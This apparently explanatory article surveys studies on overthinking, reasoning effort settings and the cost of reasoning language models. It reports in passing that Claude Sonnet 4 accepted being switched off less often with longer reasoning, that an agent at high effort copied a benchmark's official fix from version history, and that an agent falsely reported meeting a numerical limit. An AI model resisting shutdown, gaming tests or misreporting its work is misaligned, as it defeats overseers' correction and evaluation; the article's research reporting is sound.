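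Two of the tasks were counting questions with irrelevant details added. One question mentions an apple and an orange, adds a riddle about a 61% probability that they are particular varieties, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. In another version, the distraction is Python code. A third task was to predict a student's grade from facts such as hours of study and sleep. The fourth was a set of zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a long list of clues to work out who has which job, food or hobby.

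| Task | Assigned length | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with a riddle | Claude models got worse; o3 and o3-mini stayed near perfect; Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved at first | Claude and open-weight models got worse; o3 and o3-mini stayed near perfect |
| Counting, with code | Claude models and Qwen3-32B got worse; o-series improved | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse; most others changed little |
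| Predicting grades, no examples given | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 got worse; Qwen3-32B improved | Mostly flat or erratic; Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse |
| Zebra puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved overall; the rest were flat or erratic | All nine got worse |

Some of the declines were large. On the riddle questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With five riddles in the question, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural-length test, though Gema and colleagues used a compressed version of the model. In the reasoning the researchers read, models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the riddle and tried to use it.

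OpenAI's o-series models were better at ignoring riddles but had trouble with questions worded like familiar problems. One question imitates the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, but asks only how many rooms there are (one). o3 did better when Gema and colleagues added more distractions, apparently because the distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

In the grade task, hours of study predicted the real grades best. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. When the models were given examples of a few students with known grades, almost all of the models stopped losing accuracy as they reasoned for longer. This suggests that long reasoning did the most damage when the model had nothing to check its ideas against.

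Gema and colleagues also ran 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about safety-relevant attitudes. Most showed no clear trend as reasoning got longer. The exception they emphasise is a set about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 chose answers that accepted being switched off 60% of the time without reasoning and 47% with the longest reasoning. The figure for o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. These are questionnaire answers, and Sonnet 4's reasoning often included doubts about whether its stated preference was real.

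Nobody appears to have published a retest of these tasks on the leading models of 2026. Two studies from that year tested the effect of distractions, but on other models or tasks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) ranked five answers per question by length, as Gema and colleagues had done. Without distracting material, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others, one of which simulated customer service at a shop. After the researchers added misleading passages, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every benchmark.

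*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) placed stray instructions in reference text that the model should have treated only as information. Turning reasoning on made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters more likely to fail, but it helped larger models with a different architecture. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the 2025 results may overstate the problem for today's largest models.

### The confound between length and difficulty

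The simplest way to study overthinking is to collect many responses and check whether the longer ones are more often wrong. They usually are, but this is weak evidence that the extra reasoning causes the errors, because hard questions lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers.

In this invented example, a model answers 500 easy and 500 hard questions. It gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, whether it reasons briefly or at length.

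| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 360 of 400 right (90%) | 90 of 100 right (90%) |
| Hard questions | 40 of 100 right (40%) | 160 of 400 right (40%) |
| All questions | 400 of 500 right (80%) | 250 of 500 right (50%) |

Long responses are 30 points less accurate overall, although length makes no difference to accuracy within either group. Capping the reasoning would therefore leave accuracy unchanged, though a deployer who saw only the bottom row might expect it to rise. Even if long reasoning raised accuracy on the hard questions by 20 points, long responses would still be less accurate overall.

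The natural-length test compares several answers to the same question, which controls for differences in difficulty between questions but not for differences between attempts. A model that makes a mistake early may spend thousands of tokens trying to recover and still fail, while a luckier attempt at the same question is short and right. Confusion may therefore cause both the length and the error, as a reader objected in a comment on the LessWrong post *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*.

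The commenter's objection applies better to the natural-length test than to the assigned-length test, which the commenter was criticizing. In the assigned-length test, Gema and colleagues compared the average accuracy of all responses under one budget with that under another. A confused response counts towards the budget it was given, so confusion alone cannot produce a difference between budgets.

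The zebra puzzles show how much experimental design can matter. When the models chose how long to reason, all nine did worse on their longer responses, but four did better overall when the researchers assigned them more reasoning. We would expect this pattern if confusion caused both the longer responses and the errors. Gema and colleagues offer another explanation, that an explicit budget keeps the reasoning more disciplined, whereas models without one test too many hypotheses and doubt sound deductions. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The paper also describes some assigned-length results inconsistently. It reports in one passage that Claude Opus 4 improved with length on the puzzles, and in another that it improved, declined and then recovered.

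One weakness of assigning a length is that telling a model to use every token may make it pad its reasoning. Gema and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a prompt saying that the model didn't need to use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse on the riddle questions as the budget grew, so padding cannot be the whole explanation. On the questions with code, Opus 4's accuracy declined less with the second prompt.

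Prefix probing compares a response with an earlier part of itself, so differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison. Researchers can fix the cutoff points in advance and average over all responses, which avoids the noise from picking an accuracy peak afterwards. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* did this, and average accuracy rose at every preset length up to the full run. Some responses may well have lost a correct answer as they continued, but more gained one. For those models and benchmarks, a lower cap would have saved tokens but reduced accuracy.

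### Too little reasoning

Models can also stop too early or give up on a good idea too soon. Wang and colleagues (2025) called this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, and Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) summarize it in *The Deterministic Horizon* as models abandoning promising lines of reasoning prematurely. A response with this fault can still be long. A model could start ten approaches, finish none, and use 20,000 tokens. Cutting it off at 5,000 would save money but would not make it finish the first approach.

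Su and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to reason too long on simple problems and too briefly on hard ones. In the Apple puzzle experiments, models similarly reasoned less once the puzzles became hard enough. A single cap for every question would therefore reduce wasted reasoning on easy questions but not help with hard ones.

The best reasoning length also depends on the model. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between models that can sustain long reasoning and benefit from it on hard tasks, and models that do better with short reasoning regardless of difficulty. It points out that many earlier warnings about long reasoning were based on older models and did not account for this difference.

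Larger budgets still raise scores on many of the hardest benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance on some benchmarks, and let them submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, research-level mathematics, command-line tasks and expert knowledge. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones at large budgets, so tests with small budgets could understate progress between generations.

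This is compatible with the evidence of overthinking, because the budget covered a whole run of many calls, with tools on some tasks and sometimes with feedback on whether an answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning within each call to 16,000 tokens because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. A model may gain from more attempts and more checking even where reasoning longer in one stretch would not help.

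### Why accuracy might rise and then fall

*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes an inverted U in earlier experiments, where accuracy first rose with reasoning length and then fell as the output became unstable and repetitive. Some of that fall is therefore due to loops, and researchers have proposed two explanations for the rest.

Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When More Is Less*, attribute it to accumulating errors. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but every step is another chance to go wrong. In the simplest version of their model, as Guo and colleagues present it, the chance of an error at each step is

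*T* / (*N* × *M*)

where *T* is the difficulty of the task, *N* the number of steps and *M* the ability of the model. Doubling the number of steps halves the risk at each one, so this term alone doesn't make long reasoning worse. A decline appears if every step also carries a small fixed risk, such as a copying slip.

Suppose that *T* / *M* is 0.5, the fixed risk is 0.5% per step, and any error spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is 49.5% with one step. It rises to 57.4% with five steps, then falls to 49.4% with 40 and 36.6% with 100. A more capable model has a smaller *T* / *M*, so it gains less from splitting up the problem. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the best length gets shorter as models improve. The calculation leaves out a model's ability to notice and correct its mistakes, which is one of the main reasons for letting it reason at length.

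Guo and colleagues instead blame limits of attention. They argue that as the reasoning gets longer, attention spreads more thinly and the model tracks its place in the problem less exactly. The risk of error therefore rises with each step instead of staying constant. In their fitted model, it starts at about 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per step.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the risk of error per move rises as a solution gets longer, using puzzles that require putting items in a given order through permitted moves. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed at least 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. A constant risk per move high enough to give 34% at 30 moves would predict only about 70% at 10, so a rising risk fits better. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the departure from constant risk is modest over the range they measured. The spread of attention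 they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors, and they did not independently measure the mechanism that would have to account for the rest.

The test also confounds length with difficulty. A puzzle that needs 30 moves is harder than one that needs 10, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that a model would have done better on the same puzzle by reasoning less. In a more direct test of that question, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of the best length. Its accuracy improved by only 0.9 percentage points, which suggests that a habit of writing too much was not the main cause. Letting models use a program for the exact steps helped far more. Across twelve models, accuracy was 76% to 94% with tools and 17% to 42% without.

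The two explanations lead to different remedies. If errors build up because a response contains unnecessary steps, shorter reasoning should help. If the model cannot keep track of a long but necessary sequence, shorter reasoning would remove steps it needs, and the remedy is a tool that tracks the sequence for it. Guo and colleagues limit their explanation to tasks that require an exact record of each step, and do not extend it to open-ended writing or short arithmetic problems.

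Neither explanation accounts well for the fruit questions, which need only one step of addition. Gema and colleagues found that models treated irrelevant details in these questions as part of the problem, and more reasoning gave them more chances to do so. Removing the riddle from the prompt would probably help more than any token limit.

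## Comparisons of effort settings on the same tasks

Prefix probing requires the reasoning text. A deployer who can't see that text has only a cruder control, the effort setting. To test its effect, the deployer can run one model several times on the same tasks with the same prompts, changing only that setting. Because the questions are the same at every setting, differences in difficulty can't explain a difference in accuracy.

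At a higher effort setting, a model may reason for longer, call more tools, check its work more often and write a longer answer. Comparing settings on the same tasks measures the combined effect of these changes, so it shows what a deployer gets for the extra money but not which of the changes helped or did harm.

### Tasks gained and lost

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings on eight models. The four commercial models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.6-luna, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The four open-weight models were GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Inkling. On two of the four benchmarks the model answers in a single call, and on the other two it works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results over many calls.

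| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task at each setting | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 10 | Competition mathematics, one call |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | Graduate-level science, one call |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 1 | Agent working at a command line |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 44 | 1 | Agent repairing a software project |

Sun and colleagues ran the commercial models at five effort settings, from "none" to "xhigh" (extra high). They left out "max" on these models because of its price.

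On AIME and GPQA, accuracy almost always rose with effort. GPT-5.6-luna's accuracy on AIME, for example, rose from 75.7% at "low" to 96.7% at "xhigh". With reasoning on, accuracy fell only twice from one effort setting to the next, by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-5.6-sol on GPQA and by 2.0 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash on AIME.

Averages like these can hide losses on individual tasks. At "medium" effort on GPQA, Inkling solved 21 questions that it had never solved at "low", but it failed all four attempts at five that it had solved at "low". The agent benchmarks showed the same pattern. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol gained five tasks and lost eight when it moved from "high" to "xhigh", so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89.

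The way developers create effort settings doesn't guarantee that a higher setting will succeed wherever a lower one does. Kimi K3's developers penalised it in training for exceeding a token budget, and Inkling's developers trained it with a penalty per token tied to the effort level. Methods like these teach a model to use more or fewer tokens.

Chance alone could also produce the losses. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task at either setting. It will succeed at the lower setting and fail at the higher one 25% of the time, so twenty such tasks would produce about five losses and five gains. GPT-5.6-sol's eight losses and five gains are close to that. If each of those 13 tasks was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least as uneven would occur about 58% of the time.

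Sun and colleagues looked for the same reversals in published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 from "high" to "xhigh". Luck can still produce losses with four runs, since a task with a 25% chance of success at both settings would be counted as lost about 22% of the time.

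The paper concludes that the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, and describes them as observed reversals rather than systematic declines. A task that worked before may still fail after a deployer changes the effort setting, but it might also have failed if rerun at the old setting.

### Cost and behaviour at higher settings

Sun and colleagues measured unnecessary spending on the tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, where more effort could not have raised the success rate. The average cost of these tasks at the highest setting was up to 42 times the cost at the lowest. Several increases on agent tasks were much smaller. Between "low" and "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, cost rose by a factor of 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, the cost per task for GPT-5.6-sol rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Tasks that a model solves at every setting are mostly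 easy, so these ratios are weak evidence about the cost of hard ones.

Much of the increase in cost came from input tokens, not reasoning. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol made an average of 14.7 calls per task at "low" and 28.4 at "xhigh". An agent normally resends the whole conversation with each call, so the input cost rose from $0.17 to $0.60. On DeepSWE, input tokens made up 69% to 91% of the cost at every setting.

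Turning reasoning off can also make a run longer and more expensive. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls at "none" and 5.4 at "low", and the "none" runs cost 4.58 times as much.

Higher effort also changed what the agents did. The standard version of SWE-Bench Pro includes each project's version history, where an agent can sometimes find the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol opened that fix on 15.9% of tasks at "low" effort and 75.0% at "xhigh". In one "xhigh" run, the agent repaired the fault itself, then found the official fix and copied it over its own work. A run with reasoning off solved the same task without the official fix, at about a fifth of the cost.

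Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted internet access. The table shows the share of tasks that the seven models with a "low" setting solved at that setting and at the highest setting tested.

| Model | Original version, low → highest | Corrected version, low → highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
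| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

The average gain from the higher setting fell from 29 points to 11. With one run on each of 44 tasks, one task is worth 2.3 points, so the figures for individual models are rough. But together they indicate that well over half of the apparent benefit of effort on the original version came from access to the fixes. Deployers whose tasks have no ready-made solution to find should expect the smaller gain.

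Agents also checked their work more at higher settings, whether or not they succeeded. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, its transcripts averaged 6.6 checking steps at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. On tasks it failed at both, the averages were 4.3 and 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 also labelled the steps in all the models' transcripts. Extra checking doesn't help if the agent checks the wrong thing. On one task that GPT-5.6-sol passed at "low", it reported at its highest setting that its output met a numerical limit, but the grader found that it didn't.

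### Starting low and escalating after a failure

Sun and colleagues propose naïve laddering as a simple alternative to a fixed setting. The model attempts each task at its lowest reasoning setting, and a checker tests the result. If the result fails, the model starts from scratch at the highest setting, and the deployer pays for both attempts.

Let *s* be the share of tasks that the low setting solves, and *c*ₗ and *c*ₕ the average cost of a run at the low and high settings. The ladder's average cost per task is roughly

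*c*ₗ + (1 − *s*) × *c*ₕ

The ladder, which reruns a task at the high setting only if the low setting fails, costs less on average than always using the high setting when *c*ₗ is less than *s* × *c*ₕ. Here *c*ₗ and *c*ₕ are the costs of a low and a high run, and *s* is the share of tasks the low setting solves. If a low run costs $0.40, a high run costs $1 and the low setting solves 60% of tasks, the ladder costs $0.80 per task. If the low setting solves only 30%, the ladder costs $1.10. Real savings are usually smaller than the formula predicts, because the tasks that fail at the low setting tend to be the expensive ones.

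Compared with always using the highest setting, the ladder lowered the median cost across models by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% and its cost fell by 30.5%, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost rose by 88.3%. An increase that large is possible only if its low-effort runs cost at least 88% as much as its highest-effort runs, so starting low could save little.

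Sun and colleagues also report that the ladder matched or beat the highest setting's success rate for every model and benchmark. They reconstructed the ladder from results they already had rather than running it, and counted a task as solved if either attempt had succeeded, so the ladder's success rate could not be lower than that of the high attempt alone.

Sun and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving every policy two attempts. They used the DeepSWE results, averaged over pairs of runs, and counted the cost of the second attempt only when the first had failed. For GLM-5.2, the lower setting is called "high" and the higher one is called "max".

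| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% for $0.03 | 57.1% for $0.31 | 70.6% for $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% for $0.61 | 64.6% for $1.69 | 72.0% for $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% for $1.69 | 76.8% for $3.80 | 79.9% for $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% for $3.81 | 59.0% for $10.99 | 64.2% for $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% for $4.78 | 57.5% for $5.50 | 61.5% for $6.14 |

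Two high-effort attempts solved the most tasks, but the ladder was cheaper. With GPT-5.6-sol, using two high-effort attempts instead of the ladder costs about $70 more for each additional task solved. With GPT-5.6-luna, the difference is less than a dollar per additional task, so a deployer would have little reason to start at low effort.

The ladder depends on a checker because a deployer can't tell from a wrong answer alone that it should escalate. Programmers can often use automated tests, but few deployers have anything comparable for legal summaries or advice. In the study, the benchmarks' own graders did the checking. If a checker accepts wrong answers, the ladder will keep some low-effort failures that the high setting would have avoided, and may do worse than the high setting alone. Models can't yet replace the checker by choosing a setting in advance. When Sun and colleagues asked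 models to pick a setting from the task description, the models' choices had no consistent advantage in cost and accuracy over random allocation.

Software can detect an empty answer without knowing anything about the task, but retrying at a higher effort setting is a poor response. The higher setting will probably use more reasoning tokens, so under the same output cap the second call is even more likely to return no answer.

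### Models that gain and models that don't

Other comparisons differ on how often higher effort helps. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large evaluation of AI agents by Kapoor and colleagues, found that higher effort reduced accuracy in most of its runs. This count doesn't show the size of the changes, so average accuracy could still have risen if there were many small declines and a few large gains.

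Results on newer models are more favourable but depend on the model. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 210 business tasks in a simulated food delivery company. An agent searches a database of 235 tables, then acts, for example by banning fraudulent accounts or filing a forecast, and the simulator scores the consequences. The table gives average scores out of 100 for nine of the models. A dash marks a setting that a model doesn't offer separately.

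| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | – | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
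| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

Every GPT-6 model, and every Claude model with an effort setting, scored higher with each increase in effort. Claude Opus 5.5's gains shrank as effort rose, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 6 points from "low" to "medium" and another 26 above "medium". A deployer who tried Sonnet only at "low" and "medium" might have stopped there and missed the larger gain.

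Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max scored slightly lower at "high" effort than at "medium". Tomitsuka and colleagues do not attribute these drops to effort, because each is under 2 points and well within the margin of error. They suggest that returned data may obscure the purpose of the task in long runs, and that Qwen may have run out of context. All 65 runs that filled the context window came from Qwen, which has a shorter window than the other models.

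Those 65 runs are about a tenth of Qwen's total, easily enough to cause the dip. The 1.9-point dip over 210 tasks is equivalent to four tasks dropping from full marks to zero. The runs can explain it only if more of them occurred at "high" than at "medium", which is likely but not certain.

*CaveBench* shows a larger drop and gives better clues to its cause. In this test by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), a model sees seven pictures from inside a simulated physics apparatus and has to work out which controls someone operated outside it at each of six steps. An answer counts only if all six steps are right. The researchers gave 200 of these questions to GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash at three effort settings.

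| Model and output cap | Setting | Fully correct | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 8,192 | Low | 59.5% | 520 |
| | Medium | 67.0% | 1,266 |
| | High | 74.0% | 3,330 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 6,144 | Low | 15.5% | 1,841 |
| | Medium | 21.5% | 5,345 |
| | High | 8.0% | 5,870 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the benefit of effort depends on how well a model uses the extra deliberation. Gemini's drop may have a simpler cause, since many of its responses at "high" probably hit the token cap. Its average response at that setting was only 274 tokens below the cap, so at least 72% of the responses must have come within 1,000 tokens of it. GPT-6.1 Sol had a larger cap and used less than half of it on average.

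If a response contained no usable answer, the software made one more request at "low" effort, with up to 2,048 tokens. At "high", these retries raised Gemini's total from 12 correct answers to 16, still far below the 43 it got at "medium". A rerun at "high" with a much larger token cap would show whether Gemini reasons worse at that setting or only runs out of tokens.

Lin and colleagues also report that higher effort lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on one apparatus from 70% to 50%, and suggest that the model may have misread extra details in the images. Each apparatus had ten questions, so the model got five right instead of seven, a difference too small to need an explanation. On another apparatus, its score rose from four right answers to ten with higher effort.

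The benefit of higher effort can also depend on what a test measures. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 144 runs in which two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, built statistical models of how people play a word game. Each agent ran at three effort settings. Between the lowest and highest settings, median token use, excluding reused input, rose from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex and from 29,400 to 91,600 for Claude Code. Both agents wrote longer programs, and quality improved on two of the four measures and stayed flat on the others.

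### Losses from too little effort

A deployer can also set effort too low and not notice, especially after testing on tasks that the model usually gets right at any setting. On GPQA, GPT-5.6-sol scored 91.0% at "low" and 93.1% at "xhigh", a difference of only 2.1 points. On DeepSWE, the same model solved 59.6% of tasks with two attempts at "low" and 79.9% with two at "xhigh". GPQA can't show a gap that large because the model already answers most of the questions correctly at "low". To compare settings, a deployer needs tasks that the model often fails.

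"Low" effort can even give worse results than no reasoning. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% of tasks with reasoning off, 57.3% at "low" and 75.3% at "xhigh". It also did better with reasoning off than at "low" on AIME and GPQA. This may be because Sun and colleagues turned Claude's reasoning off with a separate switch and set the effort level only when reasoning was on. Claude's effort setting defaults to "high" and also affects its visible work, so with reasoning off the model was probably free to write at length and take many steps, whereas at "low" it was instructed to economise on visible work as well as reasoning.

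Many deployers never choose an effort setting, so they get the provider's default. If the provider lowers that default, a deployer's product changes even though its code doesn't. On *Argo-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 40.3 at "high", Claude's default, and 25.4 at "medium". If Anthropic made "medium" the default, a deployer with similar tasks could see the model's score fall by more than a third without any error message. Claude Opus 5.5's score would fall by about a tenth.

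Defaults also distort comparisons between providers. GPT-6.1 Sol defaults to "medium", where it scored 35.9, slightly below Sonnet 5.5 at its own default. With both set to "high", GPT-6.1 Sol is slightly ahead. Neither gap is large enough to be reliable, and "high" does not mean the same amount of reasoning at both companies.

Some changes of effort setting have no effect. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat "medium" as "high", and GLM 5.3 Flash treats both "low" and "medium" as "high". Lowering the setting on one of these models may therefore not reduce a deployer's bill.

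### Exhaustion, overthinking or chance

When accuracy falls at a higher effort setting, the deployer's best response depends on the cause. If runs are hitting the token limit, the deployer can raise the limit or lower the effort. If the model is overthinking, only lowering the effort will help. If the drop is due to chance, the deployer doesn't need to change anything.

Running the same setting twice shows how many tasks change from success to failure by chance. Failures can be attributed to a new setting only if switching to it produces clearly more of these changes. He et al. ran each configuration only once, though they had six runs at each effort level for every combination of agent, task and target measure.

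Researchers can identify budget exhaustion by recording why each run ended and repeating the failures with a higher limit. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, where GLM-5.3 flash had to write a circuit simulator. Its program handled none of the ten test circuits when the model had 100 turns, but passed when it had 200. They also found that the model's provider had been silently ignoring their output cap, so setting a limit in code does not prove that it was applied.

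If neither chance nor the token limit explains a lower score at higher effort, the remaining explanation is overthinking. Direct evidence would be reasoning in which the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it, but a deployer can't see this if the provider hides the reasoning.

| Comparison | Runs per task and setting | Limits | Which causes it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, AIME and GPQA | 10 and 4 | 128,000 tokens per call | Repeats allow a test for chance, and the high cap makes exhaustion unlikely |
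| Sun and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 1 | Time limit for each task | None on its own |
| Sun and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | 1 | 32,000 tokens per call, 250 calls, $5 per task | None on its own |
| Tomitsuka and colleagues | 1 | 500 turns and the context window, among others | Records of how runs ended can identify exhaustion |
| Lin and colleagues | 1 | 8,192 or 6,144 tokens, plus one short retry | Token counts point to exhaustion but don't prove it |

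SWE-Bench Pro's spending limit is a particular problem when comparing effort settings. A run that repairs the fault but costs more than $5 counts as a failure. Higher settings cost more, so some of their "lost" tasks could be ones that the agent solved for more than $5.

The AIME and GPQA comparison is therefore the best able to reveal overthinking, because it had repeated runs and ample token budgets. Scores almost never fell at higher effort. The largest drop, DeepSeek V4 Flash's 2.0 points on AIME (six of 300 attempts), is within the margin of error. Gema and colleagues did find that some of OpenAI's older models scored lower at higher effort settings, but on tasks designed or adapted to cause such declines. On ordinary benchmarks, most of the reported drops come from agents that ran once per task or from models working close to a limit.

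## Cost measurements and audits of hidden tokens

Providers charge for the tokens a model generates even if no answer arrives. Suppose a deployer makes 10,000 calls with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 17.9% come back empty, the rate in O'Hare's tests with a lower cap. Each of the 1,790 empty responses uses the whole cap, so the deployer pays for about 7.3 million output tokens, which cost $66 at Gemini 3.5 Flash's price of $9 per million.

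The sum is small, but it is a large part of the bill because each call that exhausts its token cap incurs the maximum output charge. If the 8,210 successful calls average 1,500 output tokens each, they use 12.3 million in total, and the failures make up 18% of the calls but 37% of the output tokens.

Two measures include this waste in the price of a working product:

cost per delivered answer = total cost / number of answers delivered

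cost per correct answer = total cost / number of correct answers

Let *A* be the average length of a finished response, *b* the cap and *F* the share of responses that finish. The output tokens per delivered answer are then

*A* + *b* × (1 − *F*) / *F*

In the example, this is 1,500 + 4,096 × 0.179 / 0.821, or about 2,390 tokens, which cost 2.2 cents. A successful call alone costs 1.35 cents. If 80% of the delivered answers are right, each correct answer costs 2.7 cents, twice the price of a successful call.

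Raising the cap increases the total bill but can lower the cost per delivered answer. If a higher cap let all 1,790 failed calls finish, at an average of 6,000 tokens each, the bill would rise by 17% and the cost per delivered answer would fall slightly, to 2.1 cents. For calls whose reasoning would never end, a higher cap only makes each failure more expensive.

### List prices and actual costs

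Models use very different amounts of reasoning, so a model with a lower price per token can produce a higher bill. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. In the first version of the study, from March, they gave eight models 11,872 questions from nine benchmarks. They defined a model's list price as the sum of its prices for a million input tokens and a million output tokens.

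| Model | List price | Actual cost of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $1,169 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $768 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $643 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $527 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $290 |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | $53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | $6.00 | $37 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | $1.50 | $23 |

Gemini 3 Flash cost more than GPT-5.2, although its list price was 78% lower. It used 208.7 million reasoning tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the highest list price, used 24.2 million. On one AIME problem that both models solved, Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 used 461, although their visible answers were almost the same length.

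The model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), which covered every pair of models on every benchmark. In May, Chen and colleagues extended the study to 12 benchmarks, including agent tasks, and the share rose to 32% of 336 comparisons.

Many of these reversals are unsurprising, judging by the individual costs in the March version. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with its reasoning off, and in 25 of the 55 reversals a reasoning model with a lower list price cost more than Haiku. These include the most extreme case, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku. Another 16 are between models with similar list prices, either Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The other 14 are between reasoning models with clearly different list prices, and Gemini 3 Flash has the lower price in eight of them. Some of these 14 are still substantial. On SimpleQA,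 a set of short factual questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 8.9 times as much as Claude Opus 4.6, although its list price was less than half as high. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2.

To check that reasoning was the cause, Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs as if reasoning tokens were free. The average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8. On the agent tasks added in May, the number of turns also affected costs, because one model could take ten times as many as another.

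Models with a high price per token can also be cheap per call. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study that set language models a graduate economics exam, found this in its pilot for the Claude Opus models, which needed only about 700 tokens per answer. The study therefore measured costs on the exam itself instead of relying on list prices.

### The same question at different prices

A trial run gives a deployer a better estimate of cost than a price list does, but a single call can still be misleading. Chen and colleagues sent each of 60 AIME questions to three models six times. On average, the longest reasoning for a question was 2.6 times as long as the shortest. GPT-5 Mini varied most, with a ratio of 9.7 on one question. The largest ratio was 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

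They also tried to predict the cost of a call in advance. Always guessing a model's average cost gave a typical error of 3.98 cents. Using the length of the prompt lowered the error only to 3.94 cents, while looking up the five most similar earlier questions lowered it to 3.06 cents. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, even this last method explained almost none of the variation in cost.

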